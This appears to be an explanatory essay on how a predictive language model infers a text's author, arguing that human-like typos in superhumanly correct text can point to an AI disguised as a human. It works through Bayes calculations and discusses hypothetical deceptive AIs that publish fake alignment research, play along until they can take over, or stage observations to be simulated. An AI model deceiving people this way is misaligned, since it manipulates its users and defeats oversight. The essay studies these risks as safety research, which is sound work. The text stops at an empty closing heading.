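# Human-like typos in superhumanly correct text: when a predictor infers an AI posing as a human

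## Why does it matter who a predictor thinks wrote a text?

A large language model is a program that developers train on huge collections of text by having it repeatedly guess the next word or word fragment. It needs more than grammar to guess well. A nervous teenager's forum post and a legal brief on the same subject continue differently, so any sign of who is writing helps with the next guess. Some AI safety researchers worry that when a text is better than anything a human could have written, its likeliest author may be an AI, and a model that continues the text will then write roughly as that AI would.

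Human-like typos suggest that a person wrote the text, but its superhumanly correct content seems to rule that out. One explanation that fits both is an AI posing as a human. Readers need to know how a model infers a text's source before they can judge whether that explanation is good and whether such an author would be worse than an undisguised AI.

### From a text back to its source

Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) work out the general problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They study predictors, models that output the text most likely to follow their input, given their picture of the world. They consider this a plausible description of the language models of the time, but don't claim to know that real models work this way. The alternatives they list range from a loose collection of heuristics to a deceptive agent trying to gain power.

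They borrow an example from an earlier report by Paul Christiano and colleagues, in which a model forecasts what a security camera in a vault will show. The forecast may show a diamond even if a thief has taken it and put a screen displaying it in front of the lens. A language model's "camera" is the whole process that leads from events in the world, through what ends up on the internet, to the scraping and filtering that turn web pages into training data. The model receives only the resulting data, so it has to estimate hidden causes such as who wrote a page, when, and with what aims.

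Conditioning means restricting a predictor to cases that match given observations, and the simplest way to do it is with a prompt. Given the opening lines of a document, the predictor in effect infers which states of the world would most probably have produced them, then predicts what comes next. If someone finds buried treasure in Toronto tomorrow, the treasure was very probably there yesterday, and a predictor can similarly infer the author of a finished text from the text itself. What it infers depends on the information it already has. Suppose it is conditioned on the fact that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. With little information about him, it might infer that he wanted to go home to his family, but with the information that he grew up in the Bay Area, it might infer that there was an earthquake.

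People who want safe output would like to condition a predictor on the fact that a human wrote the text, but they can only condition it on more text, such as the sentence "a human wrote this", a byline, or a date and a web address. An honest person, a prankster or an AI could have produced any of these. Hubinger and colleagues call conditioning on such text an observation conditional. Further observations can make a human author more probable, but never certain.

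Chess shows how a request for quality can change the inferred author. In 1990, an exceptionally strong chess game most likely came from two exceptional human players. By 2022, a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a chess engine, only because the population of possible players had changed. The same shift should happen in any field where AI systems overtake people. As AI text fills up the internet, the starting probability that an AI wrote any given page also rises.

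An OpenAI model of the GPT-3.5 generation had already shown a hint of this. Hubinger and colleagues had it write a short article on the future of AI, and the model ended the article by crediting "an AI writer". When they asked for the author at the top instead, it gave the name Sophia. The model may have detected signs of machine authorship in its own prose, or credits late in an article may go with AI authors more often. The evidence is weak either way, because OpenAI had fine-tuned the model (trained it further after the initial training on raw text), and that alone could have biased it towards describing itself as an AI.

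### What a predicted AI could do

Attributing a text to an AI becomes a problem if the predictor infers that the AI is misaligned, meaning that its aims conflict with those of the people relying on the system. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a user who conditions on seeing, one year from now, a full solution to the problem of aligning AI with human aims. Human researchers are very unlikely to find one in a year. A deceptive AI is also unlikely to exist by then and publish a fake solution to manipulate its readers. A good predictor has to compare these probabilities, and if the deceptive AI is the more likely source, the user receives the predictor's best guess at the fake solution.

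A predictor of ordinary ability couldn't accurately reproduce a superintelligence's writing, but the paper argues that its attempt could still be dangerous. Suppose a human alignment researcher tried their best to act exactly as a malign superintelligence would. Nobody should trust that researcher's advice, and hundreds of people doing the same could be a serious threat. The predictor doesn't need samples of such an AI's writing in its training data. It only needs to understand, as people can, that misaligned AIs could exist and might try to do dangerous things.

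The analogy is a good reason for distrust but a weaker reason to expect catastrophe. A mediocre imitator won't be especially good at manipulation, and careful reviewers will catch some of its attempts. The harm depends on the predictor's skill and on how much people stake on its output. Hubinger and colleagues mostly make the worst-case assumption that reading a predicted superintelligence's text is always fatal, because they doubt that any check on the output would hold, even a demand for machine-checkable proofs.

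### Typos as a repair

Their basic advice is to aim the predictor at the most useful human output one can get. From there it is a short step to making the text look human, and few things look more human than a typo. Consider this line from an imaginary proof:

> Becuase 1023 = 17 × 60 + 3, teh remainder is 3, so 17 dosn't divide 1023.

The three misspellings are surface imperfections that leave the content intact. The substance is the arithmetic, which is correct. Changing the 60 to 61 would make the line false without making the spelling any worse.

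A schoolchild could write one line with typos in it. But suppose four hundred pages, typed just as sloppily and finished in an afternoon, settle a famous open problem without an error in the reasoning. The typos don't make the substance human-achievable, meaning something a person or group could plausibly have produced without AI. The predictor has to explain both the proof and the typos. An AI writing under its own name has little reason to type "teh", but an AI posing as a human has a strong one, so the typos are evidence of posing. How much they shift the odds has to be calculated, because human authors make typos too. A user can avoid the problem by asking for something human-achievable.

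### How the combination comes about

This can happen without anyone planning it, most simply through a prompt. Someone might type a request in a hurry, or deliberately imitate a scribbled notebook page, and ask for a result that no human mathematician could produce. If the predictor treats the prompt and continuation as one document by one author, the misspellings in the prompt are evidence about who writes the continuation. A chat format weakens this effect because the typos belong to the user and are weak evidence about who answers.

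Selection can do the same even when the prompt is neat. Suppose a developer draws thousands of samples, discards those that fail a correctness check, and then discards those that sound like a machine. Each filter is sensible on its own, but together they amount to conditioning the predictor on the text being both correct and human-sounding. If the developer then feeds the surviving samples back to the predictor as examples to continue, the odd combination appears directly in its prompt.

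Training is the least visible route. In reinforcement learning a developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more frequent. Pushed to its limit, this wrecks a language model: the best strategy is to produce the single highest-scoring text for ever. So developers commonly add a penalty for drifting away from the original model. They measure the drift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a number that is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they come apart. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain what this recipe aims at. Write π₀(x) for the original model's probability of producing text x, r(x) for the reward, and β for the strength of the penalty. Training then tries to make the following quantity as large as possible:

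average reward − β × (KL divergence of the new model from π₀)

The model that achieves this is

π*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. This has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence. The original model is the belief beforehand, and the exponentiated reward acts as the evidence. The proof takes one substitution. Solve the formula for r(x), put the result into the quantity above, and it turns into a constant minus β times the KL divergence of the new model from π*. That is largest when the divergence is zero, so when the new model is π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof in a paper on AI agents, and points out that the result was already known in research that treats control as a form of inference.

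The reward makes some texts more probable relative to others, while texts with equal rewards keep their original relative probabilities. Suppose a text earns a reward of 1 if it is both correct and human-sounding, and 0 otherwise, with β at 0.1. The probability of each rewarded text relative to any unrewarded one is then multiplied by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. If rewarded texts made up one in 100,000 of the original model's output, they make up about 18% of the new model's. Halving β raises the share above 99.9%. Separate rewards for correctness and a human tone have a similar effect, because the exponentials multiply and texts with both qualities gain the most.

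After training, two texts with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the original model, π₀. The trained model will therefore attribute most correct, human-sounding texts to brilliant people if the original model did. If the original model instead attributed most of them to AIs posing as humans, training makthose disguised AIs common, and the reward doesn't distinguish them from brilliant people. A commenter on the forum post *RL with KL penalties is better seen as Bayesian inference* welcomed the result for a related reason, which is that the KL penalty lets one interpret human feedback as a way to extract a particular conditioned distribution from a predictor.

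The equivalence holds for the ideal end point of training, which real training only approximates. Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It doesn't explain why reward in experiments grew roughly with the square root of the KL divergence, and they note that models can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring system. The Bayesian reading fits filtering better, because discarding unacceptable samples and drawing new ones produces the conditioned distribution directly. Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether prediction is the best way to think about models trained on human feedback.

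### Where the idea comes from

Most of this thinking developed on AI safety forums in the summer of 2022, in posts by researchers then working with Hubinger. Adam Jermyn (2022), in *Conditioning Generative Models*, asked what a predictor would infer from a prompt that introduces Alice, "the world's best alignment researcher", who then does well on a set of test problems. Alice could be what she claims to be, a misaligned AI playing along until it can take over, or an overconfident human who got lucky. To make the lucky human less likely, Jermyn added proofs of 132 theorems to Alice's record. The proofs make her ability hard to doubt, but they don't distinguish a helpful Alice from a deceptive one, who could prove the theorems just as well. He proposed detecting a deceptive Alice with traps, scenarios in which an AI with bad aims would gain by revealing itself. He conceded that she might commit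 in advance to defecting only in ways too subtle to notice.

*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* (Arun Jose, 2022) explains why such a model might be attractive. Conditioning selects worlds by how likely they are, not by how well they serve a goal. If you ask for a lot of paperclips, you get a story about someone buying them in a shop, whereas a powerful goal-seeking AI might turn the planet into paperclips. Jose also notes that the people in a predicted world may be deceptive, and that the more unlikely the world you ask for, the less sure you can be of who is in it.

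People disagreed about how much this mattered. Under Jermyn's post, a commenter worried that a very unlikely request would lead the predictor to a world where a deceptive AI had already taken over and was staging strange events in the hope that someone would simulate it. Someone replied by asking why that would be more likely than humans happening to do something strange. The discussion under *Conditioning Generative Models with Restrictions*, Jermyn's follow-up of 21 July, returned to the same problem: how to place research from the future into the past without making a malicious AI the most likely explanation for it. By September, *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* rated the risk of a manipulative simulation as "currently very low" and argued for accepting some of that risk to reduce others, such as running out of time.

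Neither Jermyn's first post, nor Jose's, nor the discussion of AI authors in *Conditioning Predictive Models* mentions typos. The typo case is an application of their argument. The most similar case in the 2022 exchanges is the commenter's AI that stages events so that someone will simulate it. In both cases, the author that the predictor is trying to identify has created part of the evidence.

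## Why would typos point to a disguised AI rather than a human?

The argument compares three kinds of author: a human, an acknowledged AI author (an AI whose text openly comes from an AI) and a disguised AI author (an AI whose text passes as a human's). It doesn't matter here who wanted the disguise. A user may have asked for it, and nothing in the argument shows that a disguised AI has bad aims. There are six premises:

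1. A predictor weighs each kind of author by how common it is and by how often such an author would write a text like this one.
2. The substance of the text is so reliably correct that humans would almost never produce it.
3. Some AIs, acknowledged or disguised, produce substance this good fairly often.
4. An acknowledged AI rarely makes human-like typos.
5. A disguised AI often makes them, because they help it pass as a human.
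6. Disguised AIs are not so rare that their rarity outweighs how well they fit the text.

If all six hold, a disguised AI is the most likely author, and a predictor that continues the text will mostly write as one. But most of the difficulty is in how rare "rarely" and how frequent "often" have to be, and working that out takes numbers.

### Bayes' rule with three authors

Bayes' rule starts from a prior, the probability of each kind of author before the predictor sees the text. It multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the evidence, which is the probability of that evidence if that kind of author wrote the text. Dividing by the total, so that the three results add up to one, gives the posterior, the probability of each kind of author given the text:

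posterior(author) = prior(author) × P(correct | author) × P(typos | author) / S

P(correct | author) is the chance that this kind of author writes text whose substance is superhumanly correct. P(typos | author) is the chance that the text has human-like typos of this general sort, not these exact ones. S is the sum of the products for all three kinds of author. Multiplying the two likelihoods assumes that typos and correctness are independent for each kind of author. This is a simplification, since a tired person makes more typos and more errors of substance.

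All the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

| Author | Prior | Chance of superhuman correctness | Chance of human-like typos | Posterior from correctness alone | Posterior from correctness and typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.90 | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.009% | 0.7% |
| Acknowledged AI | 0.099 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 99.0% | 16.4% |
| Disguised AI | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0% | 82.9% |

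The product is 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.00005 for the disguised AI, 0.0000099 for the acknowledged AI, and 0.00000045 for the human. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.00006035, gives the last column.

Before the predictor sees any text, a human is 900 times as probable as a disguised AI. The text's correctness multiplies the disguised AI's odds relative to the human by 100,000. The typos don't change these odds, because in this example both authors make typos half the time. The disguised AI therefore ends up 111 times as probable as the human, with or without the typos. Relative to the acknowledged AI, the disguised AI starts at odds of 1 to 99. The correctness doesn't change those odds, but the typos multiply them by 500, which makes the disguised AI about 5 times as probable as the acknowledged one.

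The typos raise the probability of a human author about 83-fold, from 0.009% to 0.7%. The probability of a disguised AI rises by the same factor, but from a much higher starting point. Someone who added the typos to make the predictor infer a human author would instead have moved most of the probability from an acknowledged AI to a disguised one.

A predictor can assign probability to several possible authors. If it samples continuations in proportion to those probabilities, about 83 in 100 will be what a disguised AI would write, 16 what an acknowledged AI would, and fewer than one what a human would.

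The result depends heavily on the prior for disguised AIs. With the other numbers fixed, a disguised AI is a more likely author than an acknowledged AI if its prior is above roughly 1 in 5,000, and more likely than a human if its prior is above about 1 in 110,000. If the prior falls between these thresholds, the predictor may attribute the text to an acknowledged AI, but a disguised AI is still more likely than a human.

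### Where typos stop helping

Now suppose a human can do the task and gets the substance right one time in a hundred, with everything else unchanged. Given correctness alone, the probabilities are 47% for the human, 52% for the acknowledged AI and 0.5% for the disguised AI. Adding the typos raises the human to 98.7%, so making the text look human works as intended for a request like this. The typos nearly rule out the acknowledged AI, and most of its share now goes to the human.

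It still roughly doubles the disguised AI's share, from 0.5% to 1.1%. That hardly matters for one sample, but developers may draw thousands. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if each sample independently has a probability p of coming from a deceptive AI, the first should appear after roughly 1/p samples. For disguised AIs at 1.1%, that is about 91 samples. They add that the risk need not grow with the number of samples if only the humans are uncertain whether such AIs are likely. A model without that uncertainty will produce much the same kind of author every time.

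Somewhere between one in a hundred and one in a million, the human and the disguised AI are equally probable. Write h for the chance that a human gets the substance right. The two are equal when

0.90 × h × 0.5 = 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5

The chance of typos is 0.5 on both sides and cancels, which leaves h = 0.0001 / 0.90, or about one in 9,000. The acknowledged AI doesn't appear in the equation. Typos mostly shift probability to a human if h is higher than this, and to a disguised AI if it is lower.

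A chance of one in 9,000 is hard to picture, but it can be turned into a length. Suppose a careful person makes a mistake in 1% of the steps of a proof, and each mistake is independent of the others. The chance of n faultless steps in a row is 0.99 to the power n. It falls to 0.00011 when

n = ln(0.00011) / ln(0.99) ≈ 906

with the unrounded threshold in the calculation. A sloppily typed proof of a hundred steps is therefore still good evidence of a human, while one of 1,500 faultless steps is not. The one-in-a-million chance in the first example corresponds to about 1,375 steps.

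The threshold of 906 steps depends on the assumed human error rate of 1% per step. At 5% the threshold falls to about 178 steps, and at 0.1% it rises to about 9,100. Someone who makes mistakes in 1% of steps but finds and fixes nine in ten of them when rereading has an error rate of 0.1%. A group of people who check each other's work may do better still. The calculation also keeps the AI's chance of success at one in ten however long the proof gets, which is generous to the AI. If the AI instead makes a mistake in 0.1% of its steps, a human and a disguised AI become equally likely at about 752 steps. If the AI erred as often as a human, it would never become the equally likely author, because its chance of a faultless proof would shrink just as fast as the human's.

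Hubinger and colleagues expect that the further into the future a predictor looks, the less improbable a request needs to be to point to a deceptive AI, because powerful AIs will be more common then. In the example, the threshold would likewise fall from 906 steps to about 677 if disguised AIs became ten times as common by replacing acknowledged ones.

### How rare are typos in an acknowledged AI's text?

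The weakest premise is that acknowledged AIs rarely make human-like typos. The example assumed that one in a thousand of their superhumanly correct texts has them. Write t for that share. The acknowledged and the disguised AI are equally probable when

0.099 × 0.1 × t = 0.001 × 0.1 × 0.5

which gives t ≈ 0.005. If more than about 0.5% of acknowledged AI text has such typos, an acknowledged AI remains the likelier author. At 5% it has about 91% of the probability and the disguised AI about 9%. Acknowledged AIs are 99 times as common in this example, so typos have to be more than 99 times as frequent in disguised AI text to make up for it.

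There is good evidence that human text contains more errors than AI text, but not that the gap is that large. *Who Wrote This?* (2024), a paper on detecting AI text, used GPT-4o to mark the grammatical errors in human texts and in texts from four other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. Human texts typically needed 10 to 30 corrections, while the models' texts needed 0 to 10, and often close to none. The difference held for both news and fiction, but human news writing also had relatively few errors. A text with a handful of errors could therefore come from a human or a model, and the 0.5 for humans may be too high for formal writing.

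Some researchers already use this gap in the opposite direction, taking a lack of typos as a sign of AI. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) counted spelling errors in the reviews that ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received each year. It used this method because changing a few words lowered the confidence of the AI detectors it had tried. The paper doesn't treat the counts as conclusive, since more reviewers may be using spell-checkers. Spell-checkers also weaken the case for adding typos, because typos suggest a human writer less strongly when people leave fewer of them in finished work.

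*Linguistic traces of stochastic empathy in language models* (Kleinberg, Zegers and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct numbers. People and two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, wrote advice to a friend with relationship problems. Some got plain instructions, while others learned that readers would judge whether an AI had written the text and that their goal was to come across as human. A spell-checking program found that people made 0.81 mistakes per 100 words with plain instructions and 0.72 when trying to seem human. The models made 0.15 and 0.09, respectively.

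Neither AI figure fits the example well. The texts averaged about 195 words. If mistakes occurred independently at these rates, the chance of at least one in a 200-word text would be 80% for a person, 26% for an undisguised model and 16% for a disguised one. Using these figures in the first example, in place of 0.5, 0.001 and 0.5, leaves the acknowledged AI at 99% and lowers the disguised AI from 1.0% to 0.6%. A single misspelling in a short text would then be slight evidence against a disguise. Some of the counted mistakes may not be real, since spell-checkers also flag names and slang, but the premise can't rest on one misspelled word.

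The argument is stronger for longer texts. Over 10,000 words, the same rates give about 81 mistakes for a person and 15 for an undisguised model. A model whose mistakes were independent would practically never reach 81 by chance. But some AI texts may contain more mistakes than average, for instance because the model copied a sloppy style from its prompt. If one in 200 undisguised AI texts is like this, an undisguised AI is again more likely than a disguised one.

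It is also uncertain how often a disguised AI would produce human-like typos. With the rest of the original example unchanged, a disguised AI remains more likely than an acknowledged one only if more than about 10% of disguised texts have such typos. In the experiment by Kleinberg and colleagues, models from 2024 were told only to seem human, and they used a more casual style and simpler words rather than misspellings. A user who asks for typos would presumably get more of them. How often a predictor should expect typos from disguised AIs therefore depends on how people usually ask for the disguise, and newer models may behave differently.

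There is little evidence on newer models. *ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of visual grid puzzles, reports a few slips by GPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro that partly resemble human ones, such as a pattern shifted sideways by one square. These are mistakes in filling in a grid, and the paper's explanations for them are only hypotheses. Still, the slips suggest that an AI can make a human-looking mistake without trying to look human.

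### Errors that don't belong together

A predictor can consider which errors appear together in a text, as well as how many there are. For example, a kidnapper in Illinois in the 1970s left ransom notes with unusual spellings, which the linguist Roger Shuy took for an attempt to mislead investigators (Michigan Public, 2025). According to an article from CREST, a British research centre on security threats, the kidnapper wrote "kan" for "can" but wrote "18th" correctly and capitalised "Carlson". Scienceline (2015) adds that "precious" was also spelled correctly in a note full of basic mistakes. Investigators concluded that an educated person was pretending to be uneducated.

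In the note, the kidnapper also told the family to leave the money on the "devil strip", a name used around Akron, Ohio, for the grass between the pavement and the street. That phrase narrowed the search, and one suspect, an educated man from Akron, confessed. Linguists retell this case because the inference turned out to be right, so it is weak evidence of how often such inferences succeed. The spelling looked suspicious because few people who can't spell "can" are able to spell "precious".

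A combination of typos can be evidence of a forger even if each typo is as frequent as it is in human writing. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of people misspell "can" and 30% misspell "precious", and that 95% of those who misspell "can" also misspell "precious". Then only 0.1% of people write "kan" and "precious" in the same note. A forger who makes each mistake at the human rate, but independently, produces that pair in 2% × 70% = 1.4% of notes, which is 14 times as often as people do.

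An AI that disguises its text with the right number of typos can still look artificial to a careful reader, because human typos follow patterns. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) compared MulTypo, a program that inserts typos by imitating the way people type, with a naive baseline program at the same typo rates of 10%, 40% and 70%. People judged MulTypo's typos more natural in seven languages. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers used as a second judge, agreed for almost all languages.

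Typos without mistakes of substance are the combination that most suggests a disguised AI. Published human writing often has one kind of error without the other, but usually the factual errors are the ones that remain. *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026) examined the corrections that follow news articles and found that the articles were well proofread, with few grammatical errors, but got facts wrong. This is expected, because a proofreader can see a misspelling on the page but has to look elsewhere to find out that a date is wrong. To produce four hundred pages with every fact right and the spelling left alone, an author would need to check everything except what is easiest to check. A careful mathematician's private notes might look like that, but finished work rarely does.

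The first example treated typos and correctness as unrelated for simplicity. But if people who type carelessly also reason less carefully, a human who makes typos is even less likely to be superhumanly correct. If that chance drops tenfold, to one in ten million, the disguised AI becomes about 1,111 times as probable as the human, instead of 111. If the human would be someone careful about substance but careless about form, the chance is higher and the ratio falls below 111.

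However, a disguised AI that also imitated human mistakes in reasoning would no longer produce superhumanly correct text. It combines typos with superhuman correctness only if it imitates human spelling mistakes but not human reasoning mistakes. The example gave disguised AIs a one-in-ten chance of superhuman correctness, which assumes that many of them have this incomplete disguise. If only one in a thousand of their texts were that correct, the posterior probability would be 4.6% for a disguised AI and 91% for an acknowledged AI.

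An AI's disguise may stop at the surface because people who want its text to sound human usually also want it to be right, so they ask for a human tone and keep the correct answer. A predictor that has learned this would predict that incomplete disguises are common. An AI that chose its own disguise, and didn't have to give anyone a correct answer, would have less reason to leave the substance perfect.

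### When an AI can fake any observation

The disguised AI in the example is an ordinary one, which gets the substance right one time in ten and adds convincing typos half the time. Hubinger and colleagues also consider a malign superintelligence, an AI with harmful aims and abilities far beyond any human's. They argue that if this AI knows which observations people will condition on, it can probably arrange for the world to match them. The likelihood of those observations given such an AI is then roughly one, however strange they are.

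This is the AI from the 2022 forum exchanges that stages strange events so that someone will simulate it. *Strategy For Conditioning Generative Models* describes a version that spends a thousand years having humans produce fake safety research for people in other worlds to copy.

The post gives a formula for how much this matters. Let n be the predictor's prior probability that no such AI exists, and c the probability that the requested observation comes about naturally. The chance that the predicted world is a natural one is then

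n × c / (n × c + 1 − n)

Suppose the predictor gives such an AI one chance in a thousand, so that n is 0.999. If the observation also has a natural probability of one in a thousand, the result is 50%. If it has one in 100,000, the result is 1%. This limits what people can safely ask for, because once a request is less probable than the AI that could fake it, the predictor will more likely than not write as that AI. The prior probability of such an AI matters greatly, and Hubinger and colleagues think uncertainty about what other AI laboratories are doing could by itself make it quite high.

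More evidence of a human author doesn't lower the floor, because the AI can fake that too. A world-faking AI with a prior of one in a million, added to the original example, at first gets only 1.6% of the posterior. A user might then supply further details, such as a particular date and place of work. If each has one chance in ten under every other kind of author, two details raise the world-faking AI to 62%, and a third raises it to 94%. In practice some details would favour a human over an ordinary AI, but they would not count against an AI that can stage all of them.

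This depends on the AI knowing what people will ask for, an assumption Jermyn objected to in a comment under the 2022 post. If the AI has to guess and is right with probability p, the evidence for a disguised AI is multiplied by p. People could prepare ten different requests and pick one at random, so that p is at most 0.1.

James Lucassen, who wrote the post with Hubinger, replied with a small calculation. His example has four mutually exclusive events, each with a natural probability of 1/8, and any of them would make the prediction useful. Someone picks one at random and conditions on it. An AI that knows the list has a 1/4 chance of having staged the right event, so the evidence favours the AI by a factor of 1/4 to 1/8, or 2. But the chance that one of the four happens naturally is 1/2, and conditioning on "one of these four happens" also favours the AI by a factor of 2, so picking at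 random gains nothing over making the less specific request. Jermyn accepted this, though Lucassen wanted a proper proof before giving up on randomising, since more complicated cases might behave differently. *Conditioning Predictive Models* later conceded that malign AIs won't always know exactly what people will condition on.

Typos are unusually easy to fake. An AI would need enormous power to stage a thousand years of research or a false news record, and it would need to know in advance that someone would look for such evidence. But any language model can type "teh" if a user asks, and anyone who wants a text to look human might ask. So even a predictor that gives no probability to AIs faking evidence on that larger scale has reason to treat typos as only weak evidence against an ordinary disguised AI.

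## Who else could have written flawless text with typos?

The earlier example had only three possible authors, but there are other possibilities. A person may have retyped an AI's answer, a scanner may have garbled a clean page, or someone may have put the text together as a prompt. Any explanation has to account for both the correct substance and the typos.

A rival explanation can also defeat one part of the argument without affecting the other. The two parts are the conclusion that an AI wrote the substance of the text and the underlying worry that this AI is deceptively posing as a human for its own purposes.

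### An able human who types badly

Experts make plenty of typos. Reviewers for the ICLR conference left 7.79 typos and obvious errors per 1,000 words in 2017 and 5.54 in 2024, according to *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards*. A preliminary check in *"Dialogue" vs "Dialog" in NLP and AI research* (2025) found likely misspellings in the title or abstract of about 10% of computer-science papers on dialogue.

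Bad spelling is only weakly linked to poor content, so typos are little evidence against a human author of otherwise flawless work. In *Spelling Performance of Portuguese Children*, Magalhães, Mesquita and colleagues (2020) had 933 pupils write an opinion essay and take a spelling test. Two assistants rated typed copies of the essays, with the spelling corrected, for ideas, organisation, sentences and vocabulary. Misspellings explained 12% of the variation in quality in Grade 2, 11% in Grade 4 and 4% in Grade 6.

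Correcting the spelling first matters because raters who see the mistakes also mark down other qualities of the text. In *Don't Just Judge the Spelling!*, 51 trainee teachers gave a text lower marks for almost every quality if researchers had planted spelling errors in it. But the link between visible errors and scores can be small. In *Exploring Automated Essay Scoring for Nonnative English Speakers* (2017), the density of spelling errors had a correlation of −0.146 with human scores, or about 2% of the variation. For grammar errors, the correlation was −0.396, or about 16%. Human graders in *Are Large Language Models Good Essay Graders?* (2024) even tended to give higher scores to essays with more mistakes, perhaps because longer essays have room for more of them.

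Adults with dyslexia are closer to the imagined author. *Language skills of adults with dyslexia in English as a foreign language* summarises studies in which they kept making spelling errors, but these didn't seem to affect the quality or organisation of their ideas. The tasks were short and easy, so the results are weak evidence about writing a long proof. Still, the earlier suggestion that careless typing might cut a human's chance of flawless work tenfold now looks too pessimistic.

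The lack of mistakes in the substance is much stronger evidence against a human. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026) translates the main results of 50 papers from one of the top mathematics journals into Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. Seven of the papers left out an assumption without which the printed theorem is false. Most of these omissions were trivial. One theorem allows polynomials in zero variables, where it fails, and another contains a logarithm that becomes zero in the smallest case. By October 2026, contributors had submitted machine-checked proofs of 40 of the 50 corrected statements, so most of these results are sound once the wording is fixed.

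The translators did no better. They were mathematicians who wrote each statement by hand and then reviewed it in depth, but a later audit with AI models found mistakes in 11 of their 50 translations. *EconCSLib* (2026), a similar project in economics and computation, found minor bugs and true theorems with incorrect proofs in published papers, but no fatal mistakes.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker built on GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 papers from three leading AI venues, instructing it to ignore grammar and style. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and only 19 papers had no flagged mistakes. Between 24% and 36% of papers, depending on the venue, had at least one potentially substantive mistake, such as an invalid proof.

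Under the earlier assumptions, a disguised AI becomes a more likely author than a human once the human's chance of getting everything right falls below one in 9,000. If 19 in 2,500 papers are free of mistakes, a human's chance of writing two such papers in a row is already lower than that. But if only substantive mistakes count, about 73% of papers pass, and it takes 29 in a row to fall below the threshold. Both results assume that mistakes in different papers are independent, though some people are more careful than others. They also assume that the AI's chance of getting everything right stays at one in ten.

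The checker's errors matter too. Human reviewers confirmed 263 of the 316 mistakes it flagged, and it caught only 60% of the mistakes that the researchers had planted in other papers. Without such tests, machine counts mean little. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three language models reported "clear errors" in most published articles, and the choice of model affected the count far more than the choice of journal. Rivin (2025), in *From Euler to Today*, reports machine-flagged error rates of 3.6% to 13.6% across fields of mathematics, and errors in seven papers by Euler. But the system was judged to have got the mathematics wrong too in four of those seven cases, and the paper gives the error rate for category theory as both 0% and 6.1%.

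A typo-ridden proof that misses the case n = 0 looks like a mathematician's work. If the proof handles every such case for hundreds of pages, a human author is much less likely, unless they used a proof checker such as Lean. A person can use Lean without AI to remove every mistake from the formal argument, but it doesn't correct the spelling in the accompanying prose. If so, there should be a formal proof published alongside the text and a long history of work, because translating mathematics into Lean by hand is slow. Browning and colleagues took ten months to translate 50 statements, not including their proofs.

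If a human did write the text, there is no AI to worry about.

### An AI's text in human hands

Someone may have taken flawless text from an AI and added the typos while editing, retyping or dictating it. Mixed authorship of this kind is common. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from summer 2025. It classed 5.2% as AI-generated and about 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. In the opinion pages of three national newspapers, mixtures were about eight times as common as fully AI-generated articles. The detector can't identify what the AI contributed to a mixture, which might be the argument or only edits to the wording.

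If a person pasted an AI's proof into their own document, the typos should be in the introduction and connecting remarks, not in the proof. Dictation instead produces correctly spelled words that sound like the intended ones, such as "their" for "there".

Retyping the whole text is a poor explanation for a long flawless proof, because a typist who makes mistakes in words will also make them in formulas. Suppose a typist makes an average of one mistake in every 200 symbols. The chance that 1,000 symbols are all correct is 0.995 to the power 1,000, or about 0.7%. A typist who understood the proof would catch some of these mistakes, but understanding it would take an expert.

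An AI still wrote the substance in all these cases, so a predictor may well continue the proof as an AI would. But the predictor can't infer anything about the AI's aims from the typos, because the AI may have answered openly as an AI, without knowing what the person would do with its answer.

### Scanning errors and added noise

Typos can also enter a text after its author has finished it. Scanning software confuses letters with similar shapes, such as "rn" and "m", and programs that extract text from PDF files can split words. Bianchi and colleagues avoided older conference papers partly for this reason, and the study of dialogue papers had to filter out apparent misspellings caused by faulty extraction.

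Researchers also damage correct text on purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) tested language models on benchmark questions with added typing errors. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), researchers added spelling errors to written responses and found that an automated scoring system gave almost the same marks until about 30% of the characters were wrong. For *The Impact of Large Language Models on Task Automation in Manufacturing Services* (2025), researchers wrote 15 replies to customers, swapped and deleted letters throughout, and asked GPT-3.5 to correct them. It removed almost all the typos. Even an old model can do this, so typos in a finished text suggest that nobody tried to remove them or that somebody wanted them there.

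Errors introduced after a text was written usually leave a recognisable pattern. A scanner should garble both words and formulas, so flawless formulas are evidence against scanning as the cause. A noise program can leave the formulas alone, but it tends to spread its errors more evenly than a person would. Several copies of the same text with different typos would be nearly conclusive evidence that the typos were added later.

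Typos added by a scanner or a noise program are not evidence that an AI is posing as a human, so the predictor has only the correctness of the substance to go on. In the earlier example, that correctness put the probability of an acknowledged AI at 99%. Such typos can matter even if they are rare, because the threshold of about 0.5% for typos in an acknowledged AI's texts applies whether the typos come from the AI, a scanner or a hurried editor.

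### An AI whose user wanted a human-sounding text

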